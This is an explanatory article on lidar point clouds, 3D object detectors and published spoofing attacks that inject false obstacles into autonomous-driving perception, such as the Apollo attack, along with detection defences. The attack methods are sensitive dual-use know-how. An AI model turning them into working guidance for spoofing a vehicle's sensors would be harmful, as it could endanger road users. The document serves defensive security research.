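# How corrupted and spoofed point clouds affect 3D object detectors in autonomous driving

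## From laser returns to a driving decision

A self-driving car must detect where other road users are, how large they are and which way they face. Many of these cars get much of that information from lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and measures distance from the time each reflection takes to return. Each scan produces a point cloud, which is a set of 3D positions, usually with the strength of each reflection. A 3D object detector, now almost always a neural network, turns the point cloud into labelled boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and the rest of the driving software uses those boxes. Waymo's robotaxis combine lidar with cameras and radar, while Tesla's use cameras alone (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*).

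Snowflakes add mid-air points to a point cloud, fog hides distant cars, and security researchers have shown that outside laser light can make a lidar report surfaces that do not exist. Safety depends on whether these errors change the detector's boxes and whether the changed boxes alter what the car does.

### How a lidar makes a point

A pulsed lidar, the most common kind, sends out a flash of infrared light lasting a few nanoseconds and times the echo. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives the basic relation:

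$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\tau$$

Here $R$ is the distance, $c$ the speed of light and $\tau$ the time between flash and echo. The factor of one half accounts for the light travelling to the surface and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means the surface is 30 metres away, and each nanosecond of timing error changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

The lidar steers its beam through a pattern of horizontal and vertical angles, and takes each point's direction from the beam's angles at that moment, not from the echo. So when some other light triggers the receiver, only the distance can be wrong, and the false point lands nearer or farther along the line of sight. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) notes that sunlight and the beams of other lidars can both interfere in this way. Guo adds that lidars that sweep the frequency of a continuous beam are largely free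 of the problem, but pulsed lidars remain more popular.

Because the beams fan out, distant objects collect few points. *Face in the Beam* (2026) gives an angular resolution of 0.2° for one current sensor. If that spacing were the same horizontally and vertically, neighbouring points would lie 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 17.5 centimetres apart at 50. The back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high would collect about 2,200 points at 10 metres, fewer than 90 at 50 metres and about 22 at 100. The echo also weakens with the square of the distance, so some pulses that hit distant objects return too little light to register and leave no point. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) notes that a missing return looks the same as having no object there.

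Half-hidden objects are also sparse because whatever stands in front of them blocks the beams. A car behind a van may show only a strip of roof and one corner. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) stress in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that such a sparse cluster is still a legitimate car. A detector that ignored sparse clusters would miss a good part of the traffic, so detectors learn to put boxes around them too.

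### Damage with and without an attacker

Corruption is damage to the point cloud that no attacker caused. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts it by origin into weather, sensor faults, motion, changes to individual objects, and poor alignment between sensors. In spoofing, an attacker makes a sensor report false measurements through the physical signal it relies on, which for a lidar is light.

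Spoofing can produce several kinds of error. In object injection, false points make the detector report an object that is not there. In object removal, the attack moves or erases a real object's points, and the detector misses it. An attack can also randomise points, scattering them to unpredictable distances along their lines of sight so that the shapes in the scene are lost. Some newer lidars vary the moment of each shot (timing randomisation) or mark their own pulses so they can reject others (pulse fingerprinting). *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that manufacturers first added these features to counter interference between lidars.

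Weather and attacks can damage a point cloud in similar ways. Snow and attackers can both add points where there is no object, and fog and attackers can both remove a car from the point cloud. But weather affects points across the scene, regardless of where the traffic is, whereas an attacker may choose which object to target and when. A detector's average accuracy in snow is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform under attack.

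### How detectors group the points

A typical automotive point cloud holds around 100,000 points in no particular order, dense near the car and sparse far away. The neural networks that work well on photographs need a regular grid as input. Detectors differ mainly in how they convert the points into a grid, and this choice affects which kinds of corruption change the predicted bounding boxes.

Voxel detectors divide the space around the car into small 3D cells. *Semantic-Supervised Spatial-Temporal Fusion for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes voxels as the most widely adopted approach in driving. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) uses cells 0.2 metres long and wide and 0.4 metres high. More than 90% of these cells are typically empty, and the network skips them. For each occupied cell, it takes every point's position, intensity and offset from the average of the cell's points,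 and condenses them into one list of numbers. Later layers combine neighbouring cells and propose boxes. A point added in open air makes the network process a cell that should be empty. A point that moves a few centimetres usually stays in its cell and changes the average only slightly, while a larger shift puts it in the wrong cell. Deleting points does the most damage where a distant car occupies a handful of cells with a point or two in each. VoxelNet also caps the number of points per cell and drops the surplus at random, so false points can displace real ones in a crowded cell.

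Pillar detectors divide only the ground plane, so each cell is a column of unlimited height. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) used columns 0.16 metres on a side, condensed each into a list of numbers, and laid the results out as a flat image seen from above. An ordinary image network then finds the boxes. The method processes 62 scans a second, against 4.4 for VoxelNet. But it summarises all the points in a column together, so a false point two metres up is combined with the real points below it.

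Point detectors process the points directly, without a grid. Shi, Wang and Li (2018), in *PointRCNN*, trained a network to sort points into object and background. The network proposes a box from each object point, and a second stage corrects the box using the points inside it. Keeping exact positions helps with small objects, but it also exposes the detector to small shifts that a grid cell would absorb. If an object's points are missing, the detector has nothing from which to propose its box. These detectors also thin the cloud to save computation, commonly by repeatedly picking the point farthest from all those already picked. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022) explain in *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* that this covers sparse regions better than random sampling. It probably also tends to keep stray points in mid-air, because they are far from everything else.

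Point-voxel detectors combine the two approaches. In the design described in *PV-RCNN* (2020), a voxel network proposes boxes, and a second pass refines them using voxel features gathered at a small set of key points that keep their exact positions. Corruption or spoofing can affect either stage. *GraphBEV++* (2026) still sorts lidar detectors into point, voxel and point-voxel types, with pillars grouped under voxels, and describes the hybrids as more accurate but requiring more computation.

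### Boxes, overlap and average precision

Whatever the grouping, the output has the same form. Mao and colleagues write a detected object as

$$B = [x_c, y_c, z_c, l, w, h, \theta, \text{class}]$$

that is, the centre of the box, its length, width and height, its heading, and a label such as "car". The detector also attaches a confidence to each box.

Benchmarks compare each box a detector produces with one that a person has drawn. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by their combined volume or, seen from above, their combined area. If a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, a box of the right size placed half a metre too far forward has an overlap of 7 square metres and a combined area of 9, so the IoU is 0.78. At a full metre, the IoU falls to 6/10, or 0.6. KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings from Germany, requires more than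 0.7 for cars, so the box that is a metre off counts as both a false positive, because it matches no real car, and a false negative, because the real car has no matching box. Other benchmarks use different rules. nuScenes, for example, accepts a box if its centre is close enough to the centre of the real one.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A detector that reports only what it is sure of has high precision and low recall, and lowering the bar for confidence trades one for the other. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole trade:

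$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\, dr$$

where $p(r')$ is the precision at recall $r'$. In words, AP takes for every level of recall the best precision available at that level or beyond, and averages.

Suppose a scan contains four real cars and the detector reports four boxes, with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Only the third box is false, so the detector misses one car. Moving down the list, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches one half. The false box lowers it to 2/3, and the last box raises it to 3/4 at a recall of 3/4. The detector never reaches the final quarter of recall, which adds nothing to the score, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. Adding a false car with confidence 0.95 puts it at the top of the list and lowers AP to 0.48. If its confidence is 0.3 instead, it comes after all the correct boxes and AP does not change.

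With AP defined, it is possible to check the guesses about detector families. Song and colleagues collect results from KITTI-C, a benchmark by Dong and colleagues that adds simulated damage to KITTI scans. These are some of the AP figures for cars, in per cent:

| Detector | Family | Undamaged | Fewer points | Points shifted by random noise | Crosstalk between lidars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxel | 81.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 | 80.2 |
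| PointPillars | pillar | 78.4 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 70.9 |
| PointRCNN | point | 80.6 | 80.4 | 61.2 | 71.5 |
| 3DSSD | point | 80.0 | 77.7 | 59.1 | 46.5 |
| PV-RCNN | point-voxel | 84.4 | 82.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |

Thinning the cloud barely affects any of the detectors. Shifting the points lowers every detector's score by 16 to 21 percentage points except that of PointPillars, perhaps because its coarse columns are less sensitive to small shifts. Crosstalk hurts both point detectors and barely affects SECOND or PV-RCNN, which fits the suspicion about stray points. But 3DSSD loses nearly four times as much as PointRCNN, and PointPillars loses almost as much as PointRCNN even though it doesn't pick points as they do, so a detector's family is at best a rough guide to its weaknesses.

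### From a box to the brakes

In the traditional design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe as a modular pipeline, separate programs for prediction, planning and control follow the detector. Before prediction, a tracker links the boxes from successive scans. Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres a second and its lidar scans ten times a second. The detector puts a box around another car 30 metres ahead, and in the next scan the box is at 29.5 metres. The tracker matches the two boxes and calculates that the gap is closing at 5 metres a second, so the car in front is travelling at 10. The prediction program projects this motion over the next few seconds. If both speeds stay constant, the gap will be 15 metres after three seconds. The planner then chooses a path and speed, in this case slowing the car down, and the control program turns that plan into commands for the steering,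 throttle and brakes.

If damaged points pull the second box half a metre too close, its IoU could still be 0.78 by the arithmetic above, a correct detection under KITTI's rule. But a tracker using only these two scans would estimate a closing speed of 10 metres a second, and the forecast gap after three seconds would be zero. Real trackers smooth over more scans, which reduces the error. Still, a planner of this kind never receives the point cloud, so it has little means of telling a bad box from a good one. Kim and Kaur give the cruder example of a false object that triggers emergency braking and injures the passengers.

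The industry is moving away from this strict division toward end-to-end driving, in which developers train one system to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute the change partly to the fact that detection scores are only weakly related to good planning. They also find that many of the new systems keep structured internal descriptions of the scene, including objects, so bad points can still affect the plan even when no list of boxes passes between programs.

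AP is only weakly linked to safety, as the scan with four cars shows. Suppose the box with confidence 0.9 belongs to a car standing 15 metres ahead in the same lane, and the one with 0.8 to a car parked 60 metres away across the road. Missing either one leaves the same ranking (right, wrong, right) and lowers AP from 0.69 to 0.42. Mao and colleagues criticise AP in general for penalising near and far misses about equally, though near ones are much more dangerous. At 10 metres a second, with hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, the self-driving car needs 8.3 metres to stop. That leaves about two thirds of a second, or six scans, to detect the car ahead, while the parked car may never matter. Some researchers therefore score errors by the change in the planned path, or by the braking and collisions that follow in simulation. Scoring errors by distance alone would be a poor substitute,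 since at 30 metres a second the same brakes need 75 metres, and a stationary car 60 metres ahead in the lane is already too close.

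## Injected points against Baidu Apollo, 2019

Security researchers put false points into automotive lidars several years before anyone tested how a driving system would respond to them. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) describes an indoor experiment with a lidar facing a wall one metre away. Light from an external source made copies of the wall appear 40, 50 and 70 metres away, but never closer than about 20 metres. The lidar's own tracking program labelled the false walls "Unknown big" and sometimes "Car". It kept losing track of them, though, and gave the same false wall three different identities in under half a second, which left it little data for estimating a speed. Petit and colleagues had no complete driving system to test, so they could only suggest how one might react.

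Two years later, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Illusion and Dazzle*, made false points appear nearer to a lidar than the device producing them. In earlier attacks, the device itself would always have been the closer obstacle. The researchers used a different sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, and produced at most ten false points at once, in a single row about 2° wide. They argued that even this was dangerous. At 55 metres, the braking distance from 60 miles an hour, such a row is 1.9 metres across, roughly the width of a car, so a self-driving car would have to brake before it could check whether the points were real.

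The argument is more plausible than it sounds for this lidar, the VLP-16, because its 16 beams are 2° apart and a real car 55 metres away would also show up as a single row at most. But it holds only if the car's software would report an obstacle there, and Shin and colleagues did not test recognition or tracking. The argument is much less plausible at close range, because a real vehicle a few metres ahead fills many rows.

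Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested this missing step in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, which they describe as the first security study of lidar perception in self-driving cars. They chose Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which had more than 100 partners and production agreements with carmakers including Volvo and Ford. They aimed to inject a false obstacle about 5 metres in front of the car, where it is most likely to cause an immediate reaction.

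### How Apollo turns points into obstacles

*3D Obstacle Perception*, part of Apollo's documentation, describes how the system detects obstacles from a point cloud. A map filter first compares each point with a detailed map and keeps those on roads and junctions, which removes most buildings and trees. The filter does not remove a false obstacle in the car's own lane.

Apollo then lays a grid of 512 by 512 cells over the ground, reaching 60 metres from the lidar in each direction, so each cell is about 23 centimetres across. Like the columns in PointPillars, the cells have no divisions by height. But PointPillars learns how to summarise a column, whereas Apollo computes eight fixed numbers for each cell:

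- the greatest height and the mean height of its points
- the intensity of the highest point and the mean intensity
- the number of points
- the cell's direction and distance from the lidar
- whether the cell contains any points at all.

This summary loses information. Four equally bright points at heights of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5 metres have the same maximum height, mean height and count as four at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5 metres. The network receives identical numbers for both sets, so it cannot detect that two points in the first set lay on the road surface.

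A neural network takes the grid as input and predicts, for each cell, the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle ("objectness") and a confidence score for the detection ("positiveness"). It also predicts the obstacle's height, the probability of each class (vehicle, pedestrian and so on), and an offset from the cell towards the obstacle's centre.

Ordinary code handles the remaining steps. It ignores cells with an objectness below 0.5 and uses the offsets of the others to group cells that point to the same place. It averages the confidence over each group and discards the group if the average is below 0.1 or if it contains very few points. A box builder then fits the smallest suitable box around each remaining group, which gives the obstacle a heading even when the lidar has measured only one side of it. The boxes then go to a tracker. In Apollo 3.0, which Cao and colleagues used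 for their driving tests, they then go to separate prediction, planning and control modules.

This kind of detector is still in use. The current documentation of Autoware, another open-source driving system, lists an "apollo" model among its lidar detectors, though not as the default.

### Blind injection fails

Cao and colleagues first repeated the work of Shin's group indoors on the same model of lidar, with improvements that produced more false points over a wider angle. To find out what would happen on a road, they added the false points by computer to scans that Baidu's team had recorded in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's perception software on the result.

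The researchers added the false points as recorded, both their own and those from the 2017 study. They also placed their own points at 100 different angles around the car. Finally, they generated 100 random shapes, all 4 to 6 metres from the car. Apollo did not report a false obstacle in any of these trials.

The researchers attribute this to the false points covering too little of the scene. The points spanned 8° horizontally, whereas the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 7 metres away spans nearly 15°. Vertically, they could fill no more rows than they could on a 16-beam lidar, although Baidu had recorded its scans with a 64-beam one. A real car therefore had many more points than the researchers could inject.

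That is probably only part of the reason, because the patterns that later succeeded were under the same limits, and all of them contained fewer false points than the random shapes. The arrangement of the points must have mattered at least as much as their number.

The failure also does not show that uncontrolled points are harmless in general. Sun and colleagues later injected such points into scans for three detectors and found that the points were much more effective against Apollo 5.0, a newer version, than against PointPillars or PointRCNN. They suggest that the information lost in Apollo's view from above may be the cause.

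### Patterns chosen against the network

Cao and colleagues then used a computer search, with full access to Apollo's network, to find arrangements of false points that the network would report as an obstacle. They counted a success when Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the car. The first version of the search succeeded about 30% of the time, and an improved version about 75%.

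The 75% success rate in the paper's summary applies only to the strongest of the three levels of attacker that the team modelled. Averaged over all three, the improved search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. The tests used all 300 scans from a single 30-second drive, recorded at ten scans a second. Neighbouring scans show almost the same street, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the patterns would work on a motorway or in heavy traffic.

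The patterns were fairly stable within that drive. When the team applied a pattern that had worked on one scan to the next 15 scans, about a second and a half of driving, the strongest attacker still succeeded more than 75% of the time on average. To check whether small inaccuracies would spoil the effect, the team also repeated the laser experiment five times and applied the same changes as before to the new false points. Success rates stayed between 82% and 90%. Both tests started from patterns that had already worked, so these percentages apply to those successes, not to all 300 scans.

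Apollo labelled every successful false obstacle a vehicle, although the search did not target a particular class. This may be because detectors learn to classify sparse clusters of points as cars. A year later, Sun and colleagues used this idea to build attacks that needed no knowledge of the network.

### A sudden stop and a car that will not start

Cao and colleagues used Apollo's own simulator to test how a false vehicle would affect driving. In each of two scenarios, they supplied a series of scans in which the detector had already accepted the false obstacle as real.

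In one scenario, the obstacle appeared when the car was moving at 43 kilometres an hour, and the planner stopped the car within one second. Apollo can overtake an obstacle that is far enough ahead, but this one was too close. In the other scenario, the car was waiting at a red light and stayed there after the light turned green, because Apollo steers around a stationary obstacle only when it has enough room, by default 15 metres. Cao and colleagues warn that the sudden stop could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, and that the stationary car could block traffic.

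However, the simulator doesn't model the vehicle's physics, so the simulated car follows the planner's commands exactly. Going from 43 kilometres an hour to zero in one second requires slowing at about 12 metres per second squared, twice the hard braking assumed in the previous section and more than ordinary tyres can normally deliver. At 6 metres per second squared, the car would take two seconds and 12 metres to stop. The result is good evidence that Apollo's planner would command an emergency stop, but it doesn't show how hard a real car would brake or whether the driver behind could avoid hitting it.

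*Autonomous vehicles can be fooled to see nonexistent obstacles*, an article for general readers by members of the team in The Conversation, says the first test showed how an attacker can suddenly halt a moving vehicle, but it does not mention that the vehicle was simulated.

The result for the waiting car depends less on physics, because the car only has to stay still. But the false obstacle would have to persist for as long as the car was to be held, and the simulation also assumed that it would.

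### From recorded scans to a real road

Cao and colleagues say that their results do not demonstrate the attack in the real world. An attacker would have to keep hitting a small sensor on a moving car precisely, which the researchers had not tried. Their edited scans may also differ slightly from scans of a real attack. They added the false points to the recorded cloud and kept the real ones, but Shin and colleagues note that the VLP-16 reports only one point per direction in two of its three modes, so a false point would replace a real one. The difference is probably small because there are so few false points.

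Full access to the network is a bigger assumption. Apollo easily met it because Baidu publishes the software, and Cao and colleagues argue that an attacker could reverse-engineer other systems. Sun and colleagues object that very few companies release their perception software. To test whether knowledge of one network helps against another, they also applied 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0 to PointPillars and PointRCNN, and none worked. The 2019 success rate therefore applies to one network and is almost no evidence of how well the attack would work on a car that runs a different one.

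The choice of lidar may matter even more. Cao and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to more advanced lidars because the designs were similar. But in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured nine lidars and found that an attacker could inject a chosen pattern of points into only one, the VLP-16. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) judge that faking an object within 5 metres "remains difficult" against modern sensors and robust detectors.

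The finding about the software holds despite these objections. When a small number of points, far fewer than a real car would return at that distance, were added to an empty stretch of road, Apollo's detector reported a vehicle there and the planner acted on the report.

### Proposed defences

Cao and colleagues proposed several defences but tested none of them. The best supported is based on a successful false obstacle that contained 283 points, most of them genuine reflections from the road. The grid had mixed these with the injected points, and the clustering step had grouped them all into one object. The team therefore suggested removing ground points before building the grid, and either keeping more information about height or not flattening the cloud at all. They also suggested retraining the network on data that includes false patterns, which would presumably help most against similar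 patterns.

Other proposals would change the lidar itself. A narrower receiving angle or a stricter light filter would admit less outside light, but would also reduce the sensor's range and sensitivity. The lidar could also randomise the timing of its pulses, give them a recognisable fingerprint, or switch off its laser at random moments and check for incoming light, which would have to come from another source. Cao and colleagues expected randomisation to add considerable complexity and reduce performance somewhat. Shin and colleagues had earlier thought that slightly varying the time between shots was the best value for money, with little loss of performance.

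The last proposal is to compare the lidar with cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Cao and colleagues note that this works only while most of the sensors give correct readings. It also depends on how the software handles conflicting readings. Apollo's documentation for combining lidar and radar says that an object stays on the list as long as at least one sensor still detects it. This is sensible protection against missing a real car, but a false car detected by the lidar would stay on the list even if the radar found nothing ahead. Requiring both sensors to detect an object would remove the false car, but it would also drop any real car that the radar had missed.

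## Why a few points can pass for a nearby car, 2020

In KITTI's scans, a real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points. In their 2019 study, Cao and colleagues injected false vehicles with only a small fraction as many points into Apollo's scans, but they could not fully explain why the detector accepted them. Sun and colleagues, who included several members of the earlier team, looked for a cause that would also apply to other detectors.

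Detectors learn to accept sparse clusters of points as cars because distant and half-hidden cars look that way. Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors would accept the same clusters anywhere, even a few metres ahead on an empty road, where a real car would return many more points.

### Moving real cars closer

The team picked 100 KITTI scans with a partly hidden car and 100 with a car more than 30 metres away. In each scan, they moved only that car's points to an unobstructed spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the lidar. The result is physically impossible because the same surface returns about 44 times as many points at 6 metres as at 40.

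All three detectors in the study (Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN) detected every moved car. Their confidence stayed within 10% of the original value for nearly all the hidden cars and within 7.5% for nearly all the distant ones.

Sun and colleagues offer a different explanation for each case. Neural networks of this kind respond most strongly to local patterns. A van that hides a car may stand several metres in front of it, so the network can learn what a strip of roof and one corner look like without learning that the van is hiding the rest of the car. This explanation fits the grid-based detectors better than PointRCNN, which has no grid but made the same mistake.

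Engineers want a detector to recognise a car at any distance. Apollo 5.0 computes six numbers for each grid cell, none of which gives the cell's position. PointRCNN measures the positions of points in a proposed box relative to the box's centre. These choices are sensible for ordinary traffic, but they discard the information the network would need to detect that a cluster has too few points for its distance.

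### Success rates on three detectors

The team then used the weakness for object injection. They digitally added patterns resembling partly hidden cars to almost 15,000 KITTI scans, without using knowledge of the detectors' internals. A trial succeeded if the detector reported a vehicle at the chosen place, 5 to 8 metres ahead, with confidence above its default threshold. The average success rate was around 80%.

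This evidence is much broader than the 300 scans from a single drive in 2019, and it covers three detectors instead of one, but it still concerns single scans, with no tracker or planner involved. Only two of the patterns came from a real laser, in the laboratory, and nobody tried them on a moving car. When the team added those two patterns to the KITTI scans, the patterns succeeded in 88% of trials against Apollo, 98% against PointPillars and 75% against PointRCNN.

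The false cars lowered PointPillars' AP for cars of moderate difficulty from 76.9% to 56.7%, but PointRCNN's only from 78.6% to 71.2%. The attack fooled both detectors about equally often, so PointRCNN's AP probably fell less because PointRCNN gave its false cars lower confidence, and false detections reduce AP less when their confidence is lower.

When Sun and colleagues attacked PointPillars and PointRCNN at successive stages of training, the attack success rate rose along with AP. They suggest that the networks overfit because they ignore occlusion. A simpler reading is that detectors score higher on KITTI when they find partly hidden cars, and a detector that does this well will also mistake imitations for cars.

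The retraining that Cao and colleagues had proposed in 2019 ran into the same problem. Sun and colleagues added false patterns to the training scans in places where nothing could have hidden a real car. Attack success rates fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, while AP on KITTI's hardest cars, which include the most heavily hidden ones, dropped by more than 10%. Retraining had apparently made the networks less likely to detect sparse clusters as cars in general, rather than only in places where a real car would return more points.

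### CARLO and sequential view fusion

A car's body stops laser beams, so a lidar should get few points from behind a nearby car and none from most of its interior. If the car is a sparse fake, most beams pass between the false points and hit the road or whatever lies beyond. Sun and colleagues built a program called CARLO that uses this difference to check each box after the detector has produced it, so the detector needs no changes.

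CARLO has a slow test and a fast one. The slow test divides the box into cells 25 centimetres on a side and works out which of them a beam has crossed on its way to a point. Those cells must contain only air. The program then calculates

$$f = \frac{\text{cells in the box that a beam has crossed}}{\text{all cells in the box}}$$

For a real car, $f$ is low because no beam reaches the cells behind the bodywork. In KITTI's training scans, the values for real cars did not overlap with the values for 600 false cars, even after the team allowed for badly placed boxes. But the test takes about 100 milliseconds per car, which is as long as a whole scan takes at ten scans a second.

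The fast test takes 5 milliseconds. It looks at the cone of space that spreads out from the lidar through the box, and calculates

$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the cone}}$$

If the cone contains 1,000 points and 50 of them lie behind the box, $g$ is 0.05, as expected for a solid object. If 800 lie behind it, $g$ is 0.8 and the box is probably empty. Points from the road make the two cases harder to tell apart, so CARLO uses $g$ to decide only the clear cases and sends the rest to the slow test. It takes an average of 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

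The second defence, sequential view fusion, changes the detector. From the lidar's position, a half-hidden car appears right next to whatever hides it, while the points of a sparse fake are scattered among background points. Some detectors already combined this front view with a 3D grid or a view from above. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two of them and found them as easy to fool as PointPillars, because the grid or the view from above dominated the decision. In their own design, a first network uses only the front view to estimate each point's probability of belonging to a vehicle. An ordinary detector then receives the points with these probabilities attached, so it cannot easily ignore them.

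The table gives the average attack success rates and the AP, measured without an attack, for cars of moderate difficulty. The success rates for no defence and for CARLO cover all three detectors, while the rate for sequential view fusion covers only PointPillars and PointRCNN.

| Defence | Attack success rate | AP, PointPillars | AP, PointRCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 80% | 76.9% | 78.6% |
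| CARLO | about 5.5% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Sequential view fusion | about 2.3% | 74.1% | 76.6% |

CARLO slightly improved PointPillars because it also removed ordinary false positives, such as a flower bed that the detector had misclassified as a car. At most 0.5% of the boxes it rejected were real vehicles, all at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues conclude that losing them would not affect the autonomous car's immediate behaviour. That is reasonable in a town but not on a motorway, where a car travelling at 30 metres a second needs 75 metres to stop.

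Sequential view fusion stops more attacks but lowers AP by two to three points and requires retraining. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) argue that such a loss of accuracy may be more dangerous than the attack. They have a point, since the detector would miss real cars every day and attacks may never happen. Sun and colleagues think better training could recover the lost accuracy.

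Neither defence came with public code, so Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) rebuilt both for *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They confirmed the large reductions for false cars close in front, but found that CARLO made almost no difference farther away. The cone through a distant box is narrow and contains few points, so a sparse fake there resembles a real car by CARLO's measures.

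### Looking for the shadow

Hau and colleagues found that CARLO also does not reliably separate real pedestrians from false ones. A pedestrian's box is so small that a few points fill most of it. For most pedestrians, $f$ was zero whether the team used all of a person's points or a thinned-out copy, and the values of $g$ for real and false pedestrians overlapped.

Shadow-Catcher, a program by Hau and colleagues, examines the ground behind an object. A solid object casts a shadow in the point cloud, an area without points because no beam can reach it. In 120 KITTI scans, they found a shadow for 597 of 607 objects. The exceptions were mostly pedestrians and cars standing directly in front of something else.

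For each box the program draws lines from the lidar past the outer corners to get the sides of the expected shadow. Its length follows from similar triangles:

$$l = d\,\frac{h}{H - h}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the far side of the object, $h$ the object's height and $H$ the height of the lidar. With a lidar 1.73 metres up, a car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 8 metres away should cast a shadow 52 metres long. Shadow-Catcher then searches this area for points that should not be there, in a layer reaching only 20 centimetres above the ground so that branches and road signs do not count. Points close behind the object or near the middle of the shadow weigh most, because errors in the box affect mainly the edges.

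The team tested it on 600 scans with a false car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead. It caught 94% of the false objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real ones, usually because something taller stood behind them. With five objects in a scan, about the average in the sample of 120, that error rate produces a false alarm in roughly every third scan. A second step reduces false alarms by examining how the stray points cluster, and tells false objects from real ones with disturbed shadows 96% of the time.

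Hallyburton and colleagues got weaker results when they rebuilt the program. They point out that Hau's team had tuned its settings on the test data and used boxes drawn by people. A car has only its detector's boxes, which are less accurate.

Shadow-Catcher also has a short range, about 10 metres according to Hau and colleagues. A patch of road 2 metres square returns an average of 859 points at 5 to 10 metres, 288 at 10 to 15 and 10 at 45 to 50. Where the road returns so few points, an empty patch is weak evidence of a solid object. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), researchers later used shadows to find objects that a detector had missed, since a hidden object still blocks the beams.

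### Checking motion over time

All these checks use one scan at a time. A real car seldom appears suddenly 8 metres ahead, so *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) proposes checking detections against earlier scans. In its method, 3D-TC2, a network uses those scans to predict what should now occupy each patch of ground. The program flags any car the detector reports where the prediction is mostly background.

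On 362 scans from nuScenes, 3D-TC2 caught more than 98% of the false cars that PointPillars or the voxel detector SECOND had accepted. It caught only 57% of false pedestrians for PointPillars and 47% for SECOND. You et al. attribute the lower rates to the prediction network, which is poor at recognising people and cyclists.

Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, compared points directly and did without boxes. Their program estimates how everything in the last ten scans has moved, carries those points forward to the present and overlays the new scan. A cluster that contains only new points has no history and is suspicious. Cho and colleagues compared it with the older defences on nuScenes, using dense false objects that resemble complete ones:

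| Defence | Clean scans wrongly flagged | False cars caught | False pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 56.9% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 95.2% |

CARLO flagged clean and attacked scans equally often, so it was useless here. This may be because nuScenes used a 32-beam lidar, with half as many beams as KITTI's, so even real cars leave more gaps. The table also shows that 3D-TC2's success with cars came with a false alarm in one out of five clean scans.

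ADoPT's reported figures probably overstate its performance on the road. They rely on separate settings for dense and sparse false objects, each chosen for the best results, but in real driving there would be no way to know which kind to expect. With the sparse settings, it detected 85.4% of false objects and wrongly flagged 9.3% of clean scans. It also took 2.1 seconds, while Apollo's planner had stopped the simulated car within one second. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

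The larger limitation is that both teams tested only false objects that appeared in a single scan. A false object that persists across scans builds up a history, and the scenario in which Apollo's car stayed at a green light depended on a persistent object. Cho and colleagues expect that deleting each false object immediately would prevent this, but they did not test it.

### If an attacker could copy a whole car

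CARLO, sequential view fusion and Shadow-Catcher all depend on the false car being incomplete. Sun and colleagues concede that if an attacker could inject a full set of points, a detector arguably could not tell the result from a real car, and braking would be the safer response. Sato and colleagues later object that they have already reproduced the complete pattern of a nearby car, but this worked only on the VLP-16.

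The assumption still holds for the other eight lidars that Sato and colleagues measured. The defences may still fail on them, because the designers of those defences also modelled the attacker on experiments with the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues recommend that work on software defences move to newer sensors. Checks of motion are less exposed to this objection, because even a perfect copy of a car has no earlier movement to check when it first appears.

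### Detecting a car where there are no points

*Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) showed that some detectors take shadows into account, although Sun's experiments might suggest that detectors ignore them. The paper's attack, Shadow Hack, leaves an empty patch in the point cloud of an open road without adding any points, and the detector reports a car there.

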